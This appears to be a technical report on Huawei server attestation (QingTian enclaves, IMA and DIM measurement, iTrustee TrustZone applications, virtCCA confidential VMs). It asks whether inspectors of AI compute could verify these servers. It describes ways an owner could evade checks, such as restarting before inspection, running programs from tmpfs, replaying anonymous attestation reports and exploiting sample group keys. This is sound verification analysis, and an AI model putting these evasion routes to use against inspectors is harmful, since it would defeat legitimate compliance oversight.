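Huawei Cloud rents out servers with a different root of trust. In its QingTian system, separate cards handle each server's networking, storage and management, and one of these cards, the controller, is the root of trust for the whole server. The controller has its own processor and operating system and connects to the host over PCIe, so an intruder who took over the host would not automatically control the card that checks it.

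According to Huawei Cloud's *QingTian System Security Technical White Paper* (2025), the controller starts before the host. The controller's boot ROM verifies its firmware. The controller then verifies the hypervisor, the program that divides the host among customers' virtual machines, and lets the host start. If the start-up is abnormal, Huawei Cloud takes the machine out of service. The controller also measures the firmware, and Huawei says the key to the encrypted system firmware is released only if the start-up measurements are as expected.

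A customer can split off part of a virtual machine as an enclave, a small isolated virtual machine with no network connection, permanent storage or remote login of its own. The hypervisor measures the enclave's software image, and a security module on the QingTian card stores the results in PCRs. PCR 0 holds the measurement of the image, PCR 4 the measurement of the rented virtual machine's ID, and PCR 8 the measurement of the certificate that signed the image. The security module generates its own attestation key, and Huawei Cloud issues a certificate for the key after the card has proved its hardware identity. The module can replace the certificate every hour.

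Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation* shows how an enclave can use these measurements to obtain secret data:

1. The enclave creates a pair of keys and asks the security module for a signed attestation document that contains the public key.
2. It sends the document and some encrypted data to Huawei Cloud's key management service.
3. The service verifies the document and checks it against the customer's access rules, which can specify the PCR values.
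4. If the check succeeds, the service decrypts the data, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

The surrounding virtual machine relays these messages but cannot read the result, because the private key stays in the enclave.

An outside party can check an attestation document too, since Huawei Cloud publishes the root certificate and the verification steps. It is less clear which component creates the document, because the white paper names the security module on the card, while Huawei Cloud's *Attestation Document* names the hypervisor, which runs on the host. The difference matters to a verifier because someone who controlled the host would find it harder to misuse a signing key kept on the card.

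QingTian enclaves currently have little connection to AI chips. Huawei Cloud's *General Questions* lists two supported instance types, C7t and kC2, and the white paper advises customers who need GPUs to use a virtual TPM instead, which reports on the customer's operating system. Huawei plans an extension called xEnclave, which would join an enclave to protected environments on NPUs and let customers attest them together.

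Even with that extension, the PCRs would identify a rented virtual machine and its software, not the physical chip an inspector wants to identify. The white paper's threat model covers malicious customers, cloud employees and people who break into the data centre. It does not cover Huawei Cloud itself, which runs the servers and issues the certificates for cards that Huawei designed. A customer may accept this, but an inspector checking Huawei Cloud's compliance would be relying on the company being inspected.

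### A server changed an hour after boot

Suppose an Atlas server with a TPM starts at nine o'clock with approved firmware and an approved kernel. At ten, the administrator replaces a program on the disk with a modified version and runs it. An inspector sends a new nonce five minutes later. The TPM returns a valid, newly signed quote, and the boot registers match the approved values because nothing has extended them since start-up. The quote therefore contains only measurements from nine o'clock and does not reflect the modified program.

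The Linux kernel can fill some of this gap with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, by Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM, describes the technique. The kernel hashes a program file before running it, adds the hash and the file's path to a log, and extends a PCR, normally PCR 10. The modified program therefore adds an unfamiliar hash the first time it runs, and the entry remains even if the administrator later deletes the file. If the administrator loads a kernel module to falsify the log, the kernel measures the module before loading it, and the falsified log would no longer match the PCR.

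IMA is off by default in openEuler, and an administrator turns it on with a policy file or a start-up setting. The ready-made "tcb" policy measures programs, shared libraries, kernel modules and firmware that the kernel loads, as well as any file that the root user reads. It has two large gaps. It excludes tmpfs, a file system held in memory, so a program copied there can run without leaving a log entry. It also misses many scripts. If an ordinary user passes a training script to the Python interpreter, the kernel measures only the interpreter. An inspector could require a stricter policy, but a busy server would then produce a much longer log.

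openEuler has an extension that makes the log easier to check. Its software packages come with signed lists of the hashes of their files, so the reference values come from the publisher and not from the machine under inspection. The extension also reduces the number of slow TPM operations, and openEuler reports that measurement performs 65 per cent better than with ordinary IMA. In a stricter mode, the kernel refuses to run files that are not on a list. But openEuler does not support importing lists for third-party applications, which would exclude AI software from other suppliers.

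File measurement cannot detect a change made only in memory. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can rewrite its instructions without changing the file on the disk. openEuler's *Dynamic Integrity Measurement (DIM)* describes a tool that hashes the code of running programs, kernel modules and the kernel, and compares the hashes with earlier values. In openEuler's demonstration, someone modifies, recompiles and restarts a test program, and the next check marks it as "tampered".

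DIM misses a change that an attacker reverses before the next check. It also cannot measure code that does not come from a file, such as instructions that a program generates as it runs. It uses its first measurement of the kernel as the reference, so it would accept a kernel altered before then. The administrator has to load DIM, and by default it does not repeat its checks automatically or send results to the TPM. DIM runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could try to disable it. A second module checks for this, but it runs in the same kernel.

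An owner can also avoid these records by restarting the server, which returns the registers to their initial values. The owner could run unapproved software for a week, then restart with approved software before a scheduled inspection. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of restarts, so an inspector would see that the machine had restarted since the previous quote, but not what it ran in the meantime.

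## The iTrustee secure operating system

Huawei's iTrustee is a small operating system that runs alongside Linux on Kunpeng processors, in memory that Linux cannot access, whereas DIM runs inside the Linux kernel. Companies use iTrustee to protect the most sensitive part of a program, such as the code that holds a bank's signing key. A program that reported facts about the server to an outsider could also run in iTrustee, and the server's owner could not alter it from Linux.

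### Two worlds on one processor

iTrustee relies on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides a machine into a normal world and a secure world. Linux and the customer's ordinary programs run in the normal world, and iTrustee runs in the secure one. According to Huawei's *Principles of the Kunpeng TrustZone Technology*, the two worlds take turns on the same processor cores, but each has its own memory. A core can reach the secure world's memory and devices only while it is in the secure state.

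*PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) describes how a core changes worlds. Arm cores have four privilege levels, EL0 to EL3. Applications run at EL0 and operating-system kernels at EL1, and each world has its own version of these two levels. The secure monitor, a small piece of firmware, runs at EL3. To request something from the secure world, the Linux kernel executes a special instruction that hands the core to the monitor. The monitor saves the core's working state, flips the bit that marks the current world, and loads the state that the secure world last used.

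The isolation works in one direction only. Code in the secure world can read and modify the normal world's memory, as Azeria Labs, an Arm security training company, points out. (Huawei's confidential virtual machines, virtCCA, also use TrustZone.)

### One call from start to finish

A developer who uses iTrustee splits a program into a client application, which runs under Linux, and a trusted application, which runs under iTrustee. Suppose a bank keeps its payment-signing key in a trusted application. A payment then goes through these steps:

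1. The client application calls two functions, which Huawei's *Establishing a Connection* names as TEEC_InitializeContext and TEEC_OpenSession. It specifies the trusted application by its UUID, a long identification number.
2. Huawei's library passes the request to a driver in the Linux kernel, and the driver calls the secure monitor.
3. The monitor switches the core to the secure world. If the trusted application is not yet in memory, software in the normal world supplies its file from the disk, and iTrustee checks the file's signature before loading it.
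4. The client application places the payment details in a buffer that both worlds can read and sends a command. The trusted application signs the payment and writes the signature to the buffer.
5. The monitor returns the core to Linux. The client application reads the signature and closes the session, and iTrustee unloads the trusted application unless its settings keep it in memory.

An intruder who controlled Linux could read the payment and the signature, but not the key. They could still submit a false payment, which the trusted application would sign if it could not check the details. A reporting program would have the same weakness if it signed information that Linux supplied.

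### Who can load a trusted application

By default, Huawei decides who can write programs, called trusted applications (TAs), for iTrustee. Huawei's *TA Certificate Management* says that a developer must sign an agreement with the company and obtain approval for the service. The developer then generates a 4,096-bit key pair and sends Huawei a certificate request with the program's name and UUID, along with a file listing the memory the program needs. Huawei returns a certificate and a signed version of that file, according to *Applying for a TA Developer Certificate in a Debugging Environment*. The developer does not send the program at this step and signs each build with their own key. Huawei's certificate therefore identifies an approved developer and application, but it does not mean that Huawei has examined the code.

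This process is too slow for cloud providers that build trusted applications on demand, so Huawei's *TA Certificate Import* describes a way for customers to sign their own. The customer imports a level-2 certificate, which iTrustee then uses to check trusted applications. The import tool contains a trusted application that needs a Huawei certificate with a special permission. Huawei's *Examples* warns that after the import, iTrustee rejects ordinary trusted applications with Huawei certificates. It still accepts those that Huawei has marked as system applications.

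An inspectorate that wrote a reporting program would therefore need a certificate from Huawei or from the server's owner. An owner who imported their own certificate could stop a Huawei-certified reporting program from loading, unless Huawei had given that program system status.

### Secure memory

The administrator sets the amount of secure memory in the BIOS. Huawei's *Secure Memory Configuration* says that ordinary devices have a small, fixed amount, such as 128 MB, which would not be enough for data-centre programs. The maximum on a Kunpeng server is 512 GB, which requires iTrustee 1.6.2 and BIOS 7.12 or later.

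The BIOS reserves this memory from the server's RAM and must leave some for Linux. Huawei's *Secure Memory Specifications* also requires the reserved region to fit inside one window of the memory controller. The window's size depends on the installed modules, and is 256 GB with eight 32 GB modules on one of the processor's dies. A program that signs short reports would need very little secure memory, so capacity is unlikely to be an obstacle.

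### Which servers have it

Many Kunpeng servers cannot run iTrustee. Huawei's *Introduction* states that standard servers do not include the full TrustZone kit and that buyers must order a configuration that does. Huawei then installs the secure operating system, its boot key, a licence and suitable BIOS and iBMC firmware at the factory. A firmware upgrade alone cannot add the feature to a standard server.

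Even on a server with the kit, the secure environment is off by default because it conflicts with some other features, according to Huawei's *Configuring the Server*. To turn it on, an administrator has to restart the machine and change several BIOS settings, including the one that lets each core run two threads at once.

Huawei lists TaiShan 200 servers with one of three Kunpeng 920 processor models as suitable hardware for the kit, but no Atlas servers. An Atlas server with a Kunpeng host might support it, but an inspector could not assume so. An Atlas server with Intel processors cannot run iTrustee, because iTrustee needs TrustZone, which is an Arm feature.

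### Attesting a trusted application

iTrustee can produce a signed report showing that a particular trusted application is running unaltered. The process starts when the developer builds the program. Huawei's build tool calculates two reference hashes, one of the program's file image ("img_hash") and one of the program in memory ("mem_hash"). The developer gives these to the verifier, who can require a match on either or both.

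Huawei's *Remote Attestation of TAs* describes how a verifier checks a trusted application. The verifier names the application in a request to a service running under Linux, which forwards the request to the quoting trusted application, a privileged program in the secure world. At this program's request, iTrustee measures the target without the target's involvement. The quoting application puts the result in a report, signs it with an attestation key and sends it back through Linux. The verifier then uses an open-source library to check the signature and compare the hashes.

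Remote attestation works only while the target application is running. In Huawei's *Demonstrating Remote Attestation*, the request fails if the application has already exited, so Huawei advises keeping the test program open until the exchange finishes.

iTrustee measures the program when the request arrives, so the measurement is as fresh as the signature, whereas a TPM quote puts a new signature on measurements taken at boot. But the developer calculates the reference hash before the program has processed any data, so the hash can cover only parts that stay the same, such as the program's instructions. A match shows which program is running but not what data it has received.

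An outsider can get misleading results from the public verification tools. Huawei's *Remote and Local Attestation* notes that the secure world formats the report with the cJSON library, and that if a verifier reconstructs the signed data in another format, the signature check will fail even if the report is genuine. openEuler's *Remote Attestation (Kunpeng Security Library)* describes a test mode in which the verifier uses fixed nonces that match reports stored in the code. A successful check in that mode is not evidence about a real server.

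### Where the attestation key comes from

The quoting application signs reports with an attestation key, and a more permanent identity key vouches for it. Huawei says that the processor hardware protects the identity key and that only iTrustee can access it. The operator chooses one of three arrangements when starting the service on the server:

| Setting | Who vouches for the attestation key | Can the verifier tell which server signed? |
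|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | The server's identity key | Yes, from the identity key's certificate |
| 1 | A separate attestation service | Yes, if the service issues a distinct certificate to each server |
| 2 | A separate attestation service, for a whole group | No |

With setting 0, iTrustee generates the attestation key and signs it with the identity key. The verifier needs the identity key's certificate, which Huawei would presumably issue.

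Settings 1 and 2 use an attestation service on another machine. Its configuration includes a reference hash for the quoting application, so it can refuse to approve a server that runs a modified version of that application. The service's operator chooses its signing key and certificate, so an inspectorate could run its own service.

Huawei's documents differ on whether this service supplies the attestation key or only a certificate for it. *Remote Attestation of TAs* says the service can deliver the key. In *Remote and Local Attestation*, the quoting application generates the key on the server and imports a certificate from the service. The second arrangement would be safer because the private key would stay on the server.

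### The anonymous option

Setting 2 uses direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which lets a device prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2021), a specification from an industry body for login standards, compares DAA with two older ways to protect users' privacy. One gives many devices the same key, so revoking a leaked key affects every device that shares it. The other gives each device its own keys and has a central authority certify them, but that authority would learn which services each user contacts.

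In DAA, each device has its own secret and a credential from the group's issuer. In one standard version, the issuer has two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, and the device has a secret *m*. The credential consists of three values,

(*A*, *A*^*y*, *A*^(*x* + *xym*)),

in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponents. Before each signature, the device raises all three values to a new random power *r*. If *B* = *A*^*r*, the result is

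(*B*, *B*^*y*, *B*^(*x* + *xym*)).

The randomised copy has the same form as the original credential, so it is still valid, but a verifier cannot link it to the original or to any other randomised copy. The device also proves that it holds *m* without revealing it. openEuler's sample settings contain two secret group keys labelled X and Y, which suggests that Huawei's software uses a scheme of this kind.

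This protects customers who do not want a verifier to track their machines, but it would prevent an inspector from counting them. Suppose an owner declares 100 servers but has only one that belongs to the group. The inspector sends 100 requests with different nonces, and the owner forwards all of them to that server. All 100 reports pass the signature check, and nothing in the signatures shows that they came from the same machine.

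Some DAA schemes let a verifier choose a label under which a device's signatures can be linked, which would expose the duplicates without naming the server. Huawei's sample settings do not include this option. An inspector could reject anonymous reports and require setting 0, or setting 1 with a service run by the inspectorate. Either way, the report would identify the Kunpeng host but not its Ascend cards.

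openEuler warns that anyone who uses the anonymous option must replace the sample group keys. These keys are public, so if an operator left them in place, anyone could issue a credential to their own device and produce reports that appeared to come from the group.

### What the certificates cover

Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TrustZone Kit* says the whole operating system has Common Criteria certification at EAL4+ and the kernel at EAL6+. Huawei's white-paper chapter of the same title mentions only the EAL4+ certificate. Neither text gives the evaluated version.

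Public records list several certificates for iTrustee and a related kernel. SERTIT (2018), Norway's certification authority, certified version 2.0, and sec-certs lists a French certificate for version 3.0. *Certification Report HongMeng Kernel V100R006C00SPC020B030* (Ton, 2023) covers a Huawei microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions at the highest privilege level. All three evaluations concern Kirin chips, which Huawei designs for phones.

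| Product | Year | Country | Level | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTrustee 2.0 | 2018 | Norway | EAL2+ | Kirin 960 |
| iTrustee 3.0 | 2020 | France | EAL2+ | Kirin 980 |
| HongMeng Kernel V100R006C00SPC020B030 | 2023 | Netherlands | EAL6+ | Kirin 9000 |

The HongMeng certificate is probably the basis for Huawei's EAL6+ claim. The likeliest basis for the EAL4+ claim is a Dutch certificate for iTrustee 5.0 from December 2019, which sec-certs also lists. These certificates are hard to connect to a particular server because Huawei's server manuals use a separate series of version numbers, from 1.1.0 to at least 1.6.2, and do not show how they correspond to the certified versions.

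The Norwegian evaluation covered iTrustee 2.0 on Android phones and left out the boot loader, the secure monitor and all trusted applications. During the first penetration tests, the evaluators found ways to exploit the software. Huawei responded by tightening the rules for checking trusted applications and removing some features from the evaluation, so the certificate covers fewer features than the laboratory first tested.

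The kernel evaluation was much more demanding. Ton reports ten weeks of penetration testing and 1,200 hours of testing with unusual inputs. The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities. They also confirmed that the kernel can uniquely identify the hardware it runs on, a function that an identity report could use. But the kernel contains no cryptography, so another component would have to sign the identifier. If the server runs the same kernel, the certificate is strong evidence that the kernel isolates programs. The certificate does not cover the attestation process built on top of the kernel.

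### Known flaws and fixes

Independent researchers have found exploitable flaws in Huawei's TrustZone software, mostly on phones. Mao and Chang cite successful attacks on trusted applications and secure kernels in TrustZone systems more generally.

Huawei promotes the server version of iTrustee by citing nearly a decade of commercial use on phones, so the two versions probably share some code and may have shared some flaws. A flaw in the common kernel could affect servers, but a flaw in a phone's fingerprint software would not affect a server without that software. A serious kernel flaw would also undermine attestation. iTrustee measures the trusted applications and controls the identity key, so an attacker who took it over could sign false reports.

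Huawei's *What's New* records server kit fixes for OpenSSL in May 2023, OpenSSL and cJSON in July 2024, and the compression software XZ Utils in December 2024. The cJSON fix matters for attestation because iTrustee formats its reports with that library. The list of fixed vulnerabilities in Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing* covers open-source and third-party software, not Huawei's own code, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether Huawei has checked the server version for the flaws researchers found on phones.

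### A reporting program in the secure world

A trusted application could keep a reporting key hidden from Linux and sign messages with it, and a verifier could use attestation to confirm that the application was the approved one. These are substantial advantages over an ordinary Linux program, although an owner with physical access to the server might attack the hardware.

A trusted application would at first have limited access to the host, because it runs at the lowest privilege level of the secure world and normally works with its own memory and the buffers that client applications share with it. To examine Linux, it would need iTrustee to give it access to the normal world's memory, so Huawei would probably have to approve or write this part. Checking the kernel from the secure world is practical on phones. Mao and Chang describe a Samsung system that does this periodically for Android's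 Linux-based kernel.

With that access, a program on a Kunpeng server could check the Linux kernel and the Ascend driver for changes. It might also find commands the driver was preparing for the NPU and copies of data on their way to the card. However, it would have to interpret raw memory whose layout can change with each version of Linux or the driver. An owner could also try to disguise the work. The program shares the processor with Linux and normally runs when a client application calls it, so the owner could prevent reports by not making the call or by blocking the network.

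A program in the secure world could not directly observe the computation, which takes place on the NPU. TrustZone divides the Kunpeng processor into a secure world and a normal world, but it does not divide the processors on an Ascend card. The program might detect a command to run a certain model, but it could not confirm that the card ran that model, or rule out that modified NPU firmware ran something else.

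TrustZone allows the secure world to take control of a device, so in principle iTrustee could manage the Ascend card in place of Linux. It would need its own NPU driver, but Huawei's *System Architecture* lists no such driver among the kit's components. Even with one, iTrustee would still depend on the NPU's firmware to report what the card had done.

A trusted application could more realistically relay reports from the NPU. If the NPU could sign its own reports, the application could check the signature, add the host's identity and sign the combined report. The owner could not edit the combined report from Linux, but the information about the computation would be only as reliable as the NPU's original report.

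## Confidential virtual machines on Kunpeng

Developers have to write trusted applications specially for iTrustee, whereas a confidential virtual machine (cVM) gives similar protection to a whole Linux system and the ordinary programs on it. If a bank rents a cVM on a Kunpeng server, the cloud company's hypervisor starts the cVM, gives it processor time and can stop it, but cannot read or change its memory. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor cannot do so either, nor can another customer who runs a hostile cVM on the same server.

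A cVM can also produce a signed report on its software and the machine it runs on. An inspector could therefore run a reporting program in a cVM or ask an owner to run declared work in one.

### Arm's design and Huawei's substitute

Arm's own design for cVMs is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which needs Armv9-A processors. According to openEuler's *Introduction to Arm CCA*, CCA keeps TrustZone's two worlds and adds a Realm world for cVMs and a root world for the firmware that switches between the other three. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) runs beneath the cVMs and isolates them from one another.

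The root firmware keeps a table of which world may use each page of memory, and the processor checks memory accesses against it. When a cVM needs memory, the hypervisor selects a page and sends the RMM a request to take it. Once the page belongs to the Realm world, the processor blocks the hypervisor from accessing it. Pages can change worlds one at a time, so the host does not have to set in advance how much memory its cVMs will use.

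*virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces CCA on TrustZone, running cVMs in the secure world. The team, which included five Huawei researchers, built it because they expected to wait years for CCA chips and expected older servers to stay in use long after that. Of the 41 calls in virtCCA's interface, 37 are compatible with Arm's and four are new calls for managing memory. Software written for virtCCA should therefore need few changes to run on CCA chips.

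### The monitor and its memory

virtCCA's counterpart to the RMM is the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM). It runs beneath the kernels of the cVMs at S-EL2, an optional secure-world privilege level meant for a hypervisor and available from Armv8.4 onwards. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, stays in the normal world, where it schedules the cVMs and sets how much memory each one gets. The TMM checks KVM's requests and carries them out. The TMM has about 4,000 lines of code, which Xu and colleagues say is small enough for a mathematical proof of correctness, though they do not present one.

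The TMM separates cVMs from each other with a second layer of address translation. The processor uses a table controlled by the TMM to convert the addresses that a cVM's kernel treats as physical into real physical addresses. If a cVM's table has no entry for another cVM's memory, the first cVM cannot address that memory.

Separating cVMs from the host is harder, because TrustZone's memory filter can mark only eight regions. Moving single pages between worlds, as CCA does, would soon use them up. virtCCA instead reserves one continuous block of secure memory at start-up. When KVM requests memory for a cVM, the TMM allocates part of this block and copies the cVM's files into it from normal memory. In Huawei's product, the administrator sets the block's size in the BIOS, as for iTrustee, and Huawei specifies a minimum of 4 GB. Ordinary programs cannot use this memory even when no cVM is running.

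The researchers also built a version of virtCCA for processors without S-EL2, in which the TMM runs with the firmware at EL3. The TMM makes each cVM's page tables read-only and inspects every change the cVM tries to make to them. This version needs more changes to the guest's kernel. In its white paper, Huawei describes only the version that uses S-EL2.

### From creation to destruction

A customer can make a cVM prove itself before it receives any secrets. In the procedure that Huawei documents, combined with the account by Xu and colleagues, the cVM goes through these steps:

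1. The customer sends the host a configuration, a kernel, a temporary file system and a device tree, which is a file that describes the virtual hardware. None of these should contain secrets.
2. KVM asks the TMM to create the cVM. The TMM copies the initial code and data into secure memory and measures them as it does so.
3. KVM activates the cVM. The initial measurement is now fixed until the cVM's destruction.
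4. The cVM starts from the temporary file system and waits for the customer, who requests a report and checks it. If the report is satisfactory, the customer sends the key to the main disk over an encrypted channel.
5. The cVM unlocks the disk and starts work. Whenever it needs help from the host, the processor first enters the TMM, which saves the cVM's state and removes sensitive values before KVM takes over.
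6. When KVM destroys the cVM, the TMM clears its memory so that the next user cannot read what is left.

Network and disk traffic normally passes through a buffer shared by the cVM and the host, which is 64 MB by default according to Huawei's *Constraints*. The host can read this buffer, so programs in the cVM have to encrypt anything confidential before sending it.

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no physical access to the server. They exclude attacks that read memory chips or tap the wires between components, as well as side channels and denial of service. They also trust the processor, the TMM and the firmware. These assumptions suit a bank worried about remote intruders, but they don't suit an inspector who suspects the server's owner, because the owner has physical access.

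### Test results

Xu and colleagues tested the S-EL2 version on an unnamed early Armv8.4 server with 64 cores and 64 GB of memory, and the other version on a Kunpeng 920 without S-EL2. Each cVM had two virtual processors and 512 MB of memory. The average slowdown on calculations that involve no input or output was 1.8 per cent with S-EL2 and 0.8 per cent without it.

Switching between worlds costs more. A signal from one virtual processor to another took 3.42 microseconds in a cVM with S-EL2, against 1.93 in an ordinary virtual machine. The researchers then ran five larger benchmarks, mostly web and database servers. These are their measurements for the S-EL2 server, with the change worked out from them:

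| Benchmark | Ordinary virtual machine | cVM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (requests per second) | 18,703 | 15,885 | 15% slower |
| Memcached (operations per second) | 493,314 | 425,533 | 14% slower |
| Redis (requests per second) | 1,157,936 | 1,150,684 | 1% slower |
| MongoDB (operations per second) | 1,930 | 2,258 | 17% faster |
| Hackbench (seconds) | 0.564 | 0.585 | 4% slower |

Some of the percentages in the paper's text don't match its measurements. The researchers write that the overhead for workloads like Apache is 29.7 per cent, about twice what their measurements show. They also write that Memcached lost about a third of its speed on the Kunpeng 920, but their figures show a gain of 68 per cent. The results support the general conclusion that a cVM is fast enough for ordinary server work, but the individual percentages are unreliable. None of the benchmarks used an AI model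 or an accelerator.

### What the report contains

The attestation report consists of a platform token, which describes the server, and a cVM token, which describes one cVM on it. The platform's attestation key signs the platform token. The manufacturer installs this key and its certificate when it makes the hardware, and the key stays in the root of trust, where neither the TMM nor the main firmware can read it. A second key, created during start-up for the TMM's use, signs the cVM tokens.

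openEuler's software kit for virtCCA includes a file, adapted from code by Arm (2023), that defines every claim in the two tokens. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, explain what the claims mean. Their draft covers a later version of the format, but the claims below appear in both.

| Token | Claim | Content | What it identifies |
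|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Instance ID | Unique identifier of the platform's attestation key | One particular machine |
| Platform | Implementation ID | Identifier of the platform's design | Hardware model |
| Platform | Configuration | Chosen options, such as the level of memory protection | Hardware settings |
| Platform | Lifecycle | Whether the platform is secured, in debug mode or decommissioned | Hardware state |
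| Platform | Software components | For each: type, measurement, version, signer and hash algorithm | Firmware, including the TMM |
| Platform | Challenge | Hash of the public key in the cVM token | Nothing; links the tokens |
| Platform | Profile | Version of the token format | Nothing |
| Platform | Verification service | Suggested address of a service that can check the token | Nothing |
| Platform | Hash algorithm | Name of the algorithm | Nothing |
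| cVM | Initial measurement | Hash of the cVM's starting memory and state | Software |
| cVM | Extensible measurements | Four values that the cVM's own software can extend | Software |
| cVM | Personalisation value | A value supplied when the host creates the cVM | A label for the cVM |
| cVM | Challenge | The verifier's nonce | Nothing; shows freshness |
| cVM | Public key | Key that checks this token's signature | The signing key |
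| cVM | Hash algorithm | Name of the algorithm for the measurements | Nothing |
| cVM | Key hash algorithm | Name of the algorithm for the link between tokens | Nothing |

Only the instance ID distinguishes one machine from another of the same model. It belongs to the Kunpeng platform. No claim identifies an Ascend card or any other attached device, and none gives a location.

The TMM calculates the initial measurement in the cVM token before the cVM runs, using the same extend rule as a TPM. Once the cVM is running, its own software can measure the programs it loads and have the TMM add the results to the token's extensible values. This software cannot erase earlier entries, but it can leave programs unrecorded. An inspector would therefore need to recognise the initial software, and know that it records what it loads, before relying on the later measurements.

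### Checking a report

The verifier needs an expected value for the initial measurement. Huawei's *Deploying the Remote Attestation SDK* describes a tool that calculates it from the cVM's UEFI firmware, its device tree and settings such as the number of virtual processors. The tool uses 40-bit addresses by default, but a newer openEuler release widened the addresses in its virtual machines to 43 bits. A verifier who kept the default could therefore reject a genuine cVM.

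The tool's inputs do not include a Linux kernel, so the initial measurement of a cVM that starts through UEFI firmware appears to identify the firmware but not the operating system it loads. The verifier would have to identify the kernel from the extensible measurements and an event log, much as with a TPM.

openEuler's sample verifier, part of *virtCCA_sdk*, has separate source files for validating the token, reading the event log and checking the platform's firmware. Huawei gives this order for the checks when a cVM starts:

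1. The verifier takes the hash of the platform's public key from the platform token and sends it to an attestation server.
2. The server returns the key's certificate chain and the reference values for the platform's firmware.
3. The customer calculates the expected initial measurement from the files they sent to the host.
4. The verifier checks both tokens, then compares the initial measurement with the expected value.
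5. It compares the platform's measurements with the server's reference values.

Let *P* be the public key in the platform's certificate and *V* the public key in the cVM token. If *c* is the platform token's challenge, the signatures and the link between the tokens are valid only if

Verify(*P*, platform token) = true, *c* = Hash(*V*) and Verify(*V*, cVM token) = true.

The verifier also confirms that the challenge in the cVM token is the nonce it just sent. Frost and colleagues make the check on *c* mandatory, because without it an owner could combine a token from an approved server with a cVM token from elsewhere.

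The sample's file history suggests that its developers added the comparison of firmware components after most of the other checks. A verifier built from an early copy may therefore accept the right cVM on a server with outdated firmware.

Only the cVM token contains the verifier's nonce. In Arm's reference design, the monitor obtains the platform token at startup, so that token can be as old as the last restart. This is safe as long as the key that signs cVM tokens stays secret. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker who took over the TMM could not forge a report that passes verification, because the TMM has no access to the platform's key. That holds if the attacker alters the TMM before it starts, since its measurement would change. But an attacker who exploited a flaw in the running TMM might copy the key that signs cVM tokens. They could then attach the genuine platform token, with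 its approved measurements, to any cVM token they forged.

The TMM's measurement is also hard for an outsider to interpret. Huawei supplies the TMM and lists decrypting it as one of the BIOS's functions, so the copy in the server is encrypted. As with Huawei's other encrypted firmware, a matching hash would show that the server runs the approved version, but not what that version does.

### Two generations of product

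Huawei sells virtCCA as the Confidential Computing TEE Kit. Huawei's *Availability* restricts it to four newer Kunpeng 920 models, the 7250Y, 7260Y, 7270Z and 7280Z, so a data sheet that lists only "Kunpeng 920" does not show whether a server can run it. The server also needs a licence file before the administrator can turn the feature on in the BIOS. Huawei installs the TMM and suitable firmware at the factory.

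Its successor, the CCA Kit, uses Arm's Realm world and runs on the Kunpeng 950. Huawei's *V1.0 Documentation* lists it under release 26.1.RC1 of BoostKit, the software family that includes both kits. Wccftech, a technology news site, reported that Huawei planned to launch the Kunpeng 950 by the fourth quarter of 2026. Few servers in use can have that chip yet, and no update can add the Realm world to a Kunpeng 920.

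| | TEE Kit | CCA Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Four newer Kunpeng 920 models | Kunpeng 950 |
| Home of the cVMs | TrustZone's secure world | Realm world |
| Monitor | TMM | RMM |
| Memory encryption | Listed as a feature | Not listed separately, but part of Arm's design |
| Key tied to one cVM | Yes | Not listed |
| Move to another server while running | Yes, if no device is attached directly | Not listed |
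| Availability | Documented product that needs a licence | First version, for a new processor |

Memory encryption matters most against someone with access to the machine. Huawei says the TEE Kit automatically encrypts memory with a key derived from the hardware, to prevent "near-end attacks" such as reading data from the memory modules. This goes beyond the 2023 paper, which excluded such attacks. Huawei does not say whether the encryption also detects altered data. Without such a check, an owner might overwrite parts of memory that he could not read.

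The evidence for the CCA Kit is less direct, because Huawei names encryption among the ways CCA protects data but does not list it among the kit's features. Frost and colleagues write that every system with Arm's Realm hardware will have to encrypt each world's memory separately, so a Kunpeng 950 that follows Arm's design should do so. A verifier can learn more from the configuration claim, whose expected contents include four levels of memory protection: none, encryption, encryption with integrity checks, and protection against the replay of old data.

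Attestation has changed little between the kits. In the CCA Kit, Huawei replaces the TMM and its calls with the RMM and Arm's calls, but keeps the same sequence for creating the cVM and requesting the report. The customer still depends on an attestation service for the certificates. Frost and colleagues' later token format adds optional claims, including one for a record of the hardware's manufacture and testing, but Huawei does not say whether the Kunpeng 950 uses them.

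Huawei's *Specifications* report an average overhead below 5 per cent for the CCA Kit on three sets of processor and system benchmarks. One cVM can have up to 512 GB of memory and all but one of the server's cores. That is enough to prepare data and control a model on an accelerator, but the cVM also needs a protected connection to the accelerator.

### Handing a device to a cVM

A device such as an NPU can read and write the server's memory directly, and in an ordinary server the host controls this access. Huawei's Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA) framework moves that control into the secure world without requiring any change to the device.

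CoDA relies on two parts of the Kunpeng processor. The PCI protection controller (PCIPC) is a switch in the circuit that connects the processor to its PCIe devices. Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)* states that only software in the TEE can reach a device that the PCIPC protects. The system memory management unit (SMMU) translates the addresses that devices use when they access memory. CoDA gives the SMMU a separate translation table in the secure world, and the host cannot edit that table.

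To give a cVM direct access to a device, an administrator enters the device's PCIe address, such as 17:00.0, in the cVM's configuration file. The processor then blocks the host's commands to the device, while the cVM loads the ordinary driver and uses the device directly. The SMMU sends the device's reads and writes to the cVM's memory. Transfers are faster because they don't pass through the shared buffer. In Huawei's tests with solid-state drives, a cVM with direct access performed as well as an ordinary virtual machine.

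Some network cards and drives can appear as several virtual devices so that several virtual machines can share them. According to Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough*, giving one of these virtual devices to a cVM permanently moves the whole physical device into the secure state. Huawei lists no NPU among the devices that can be shared this way.

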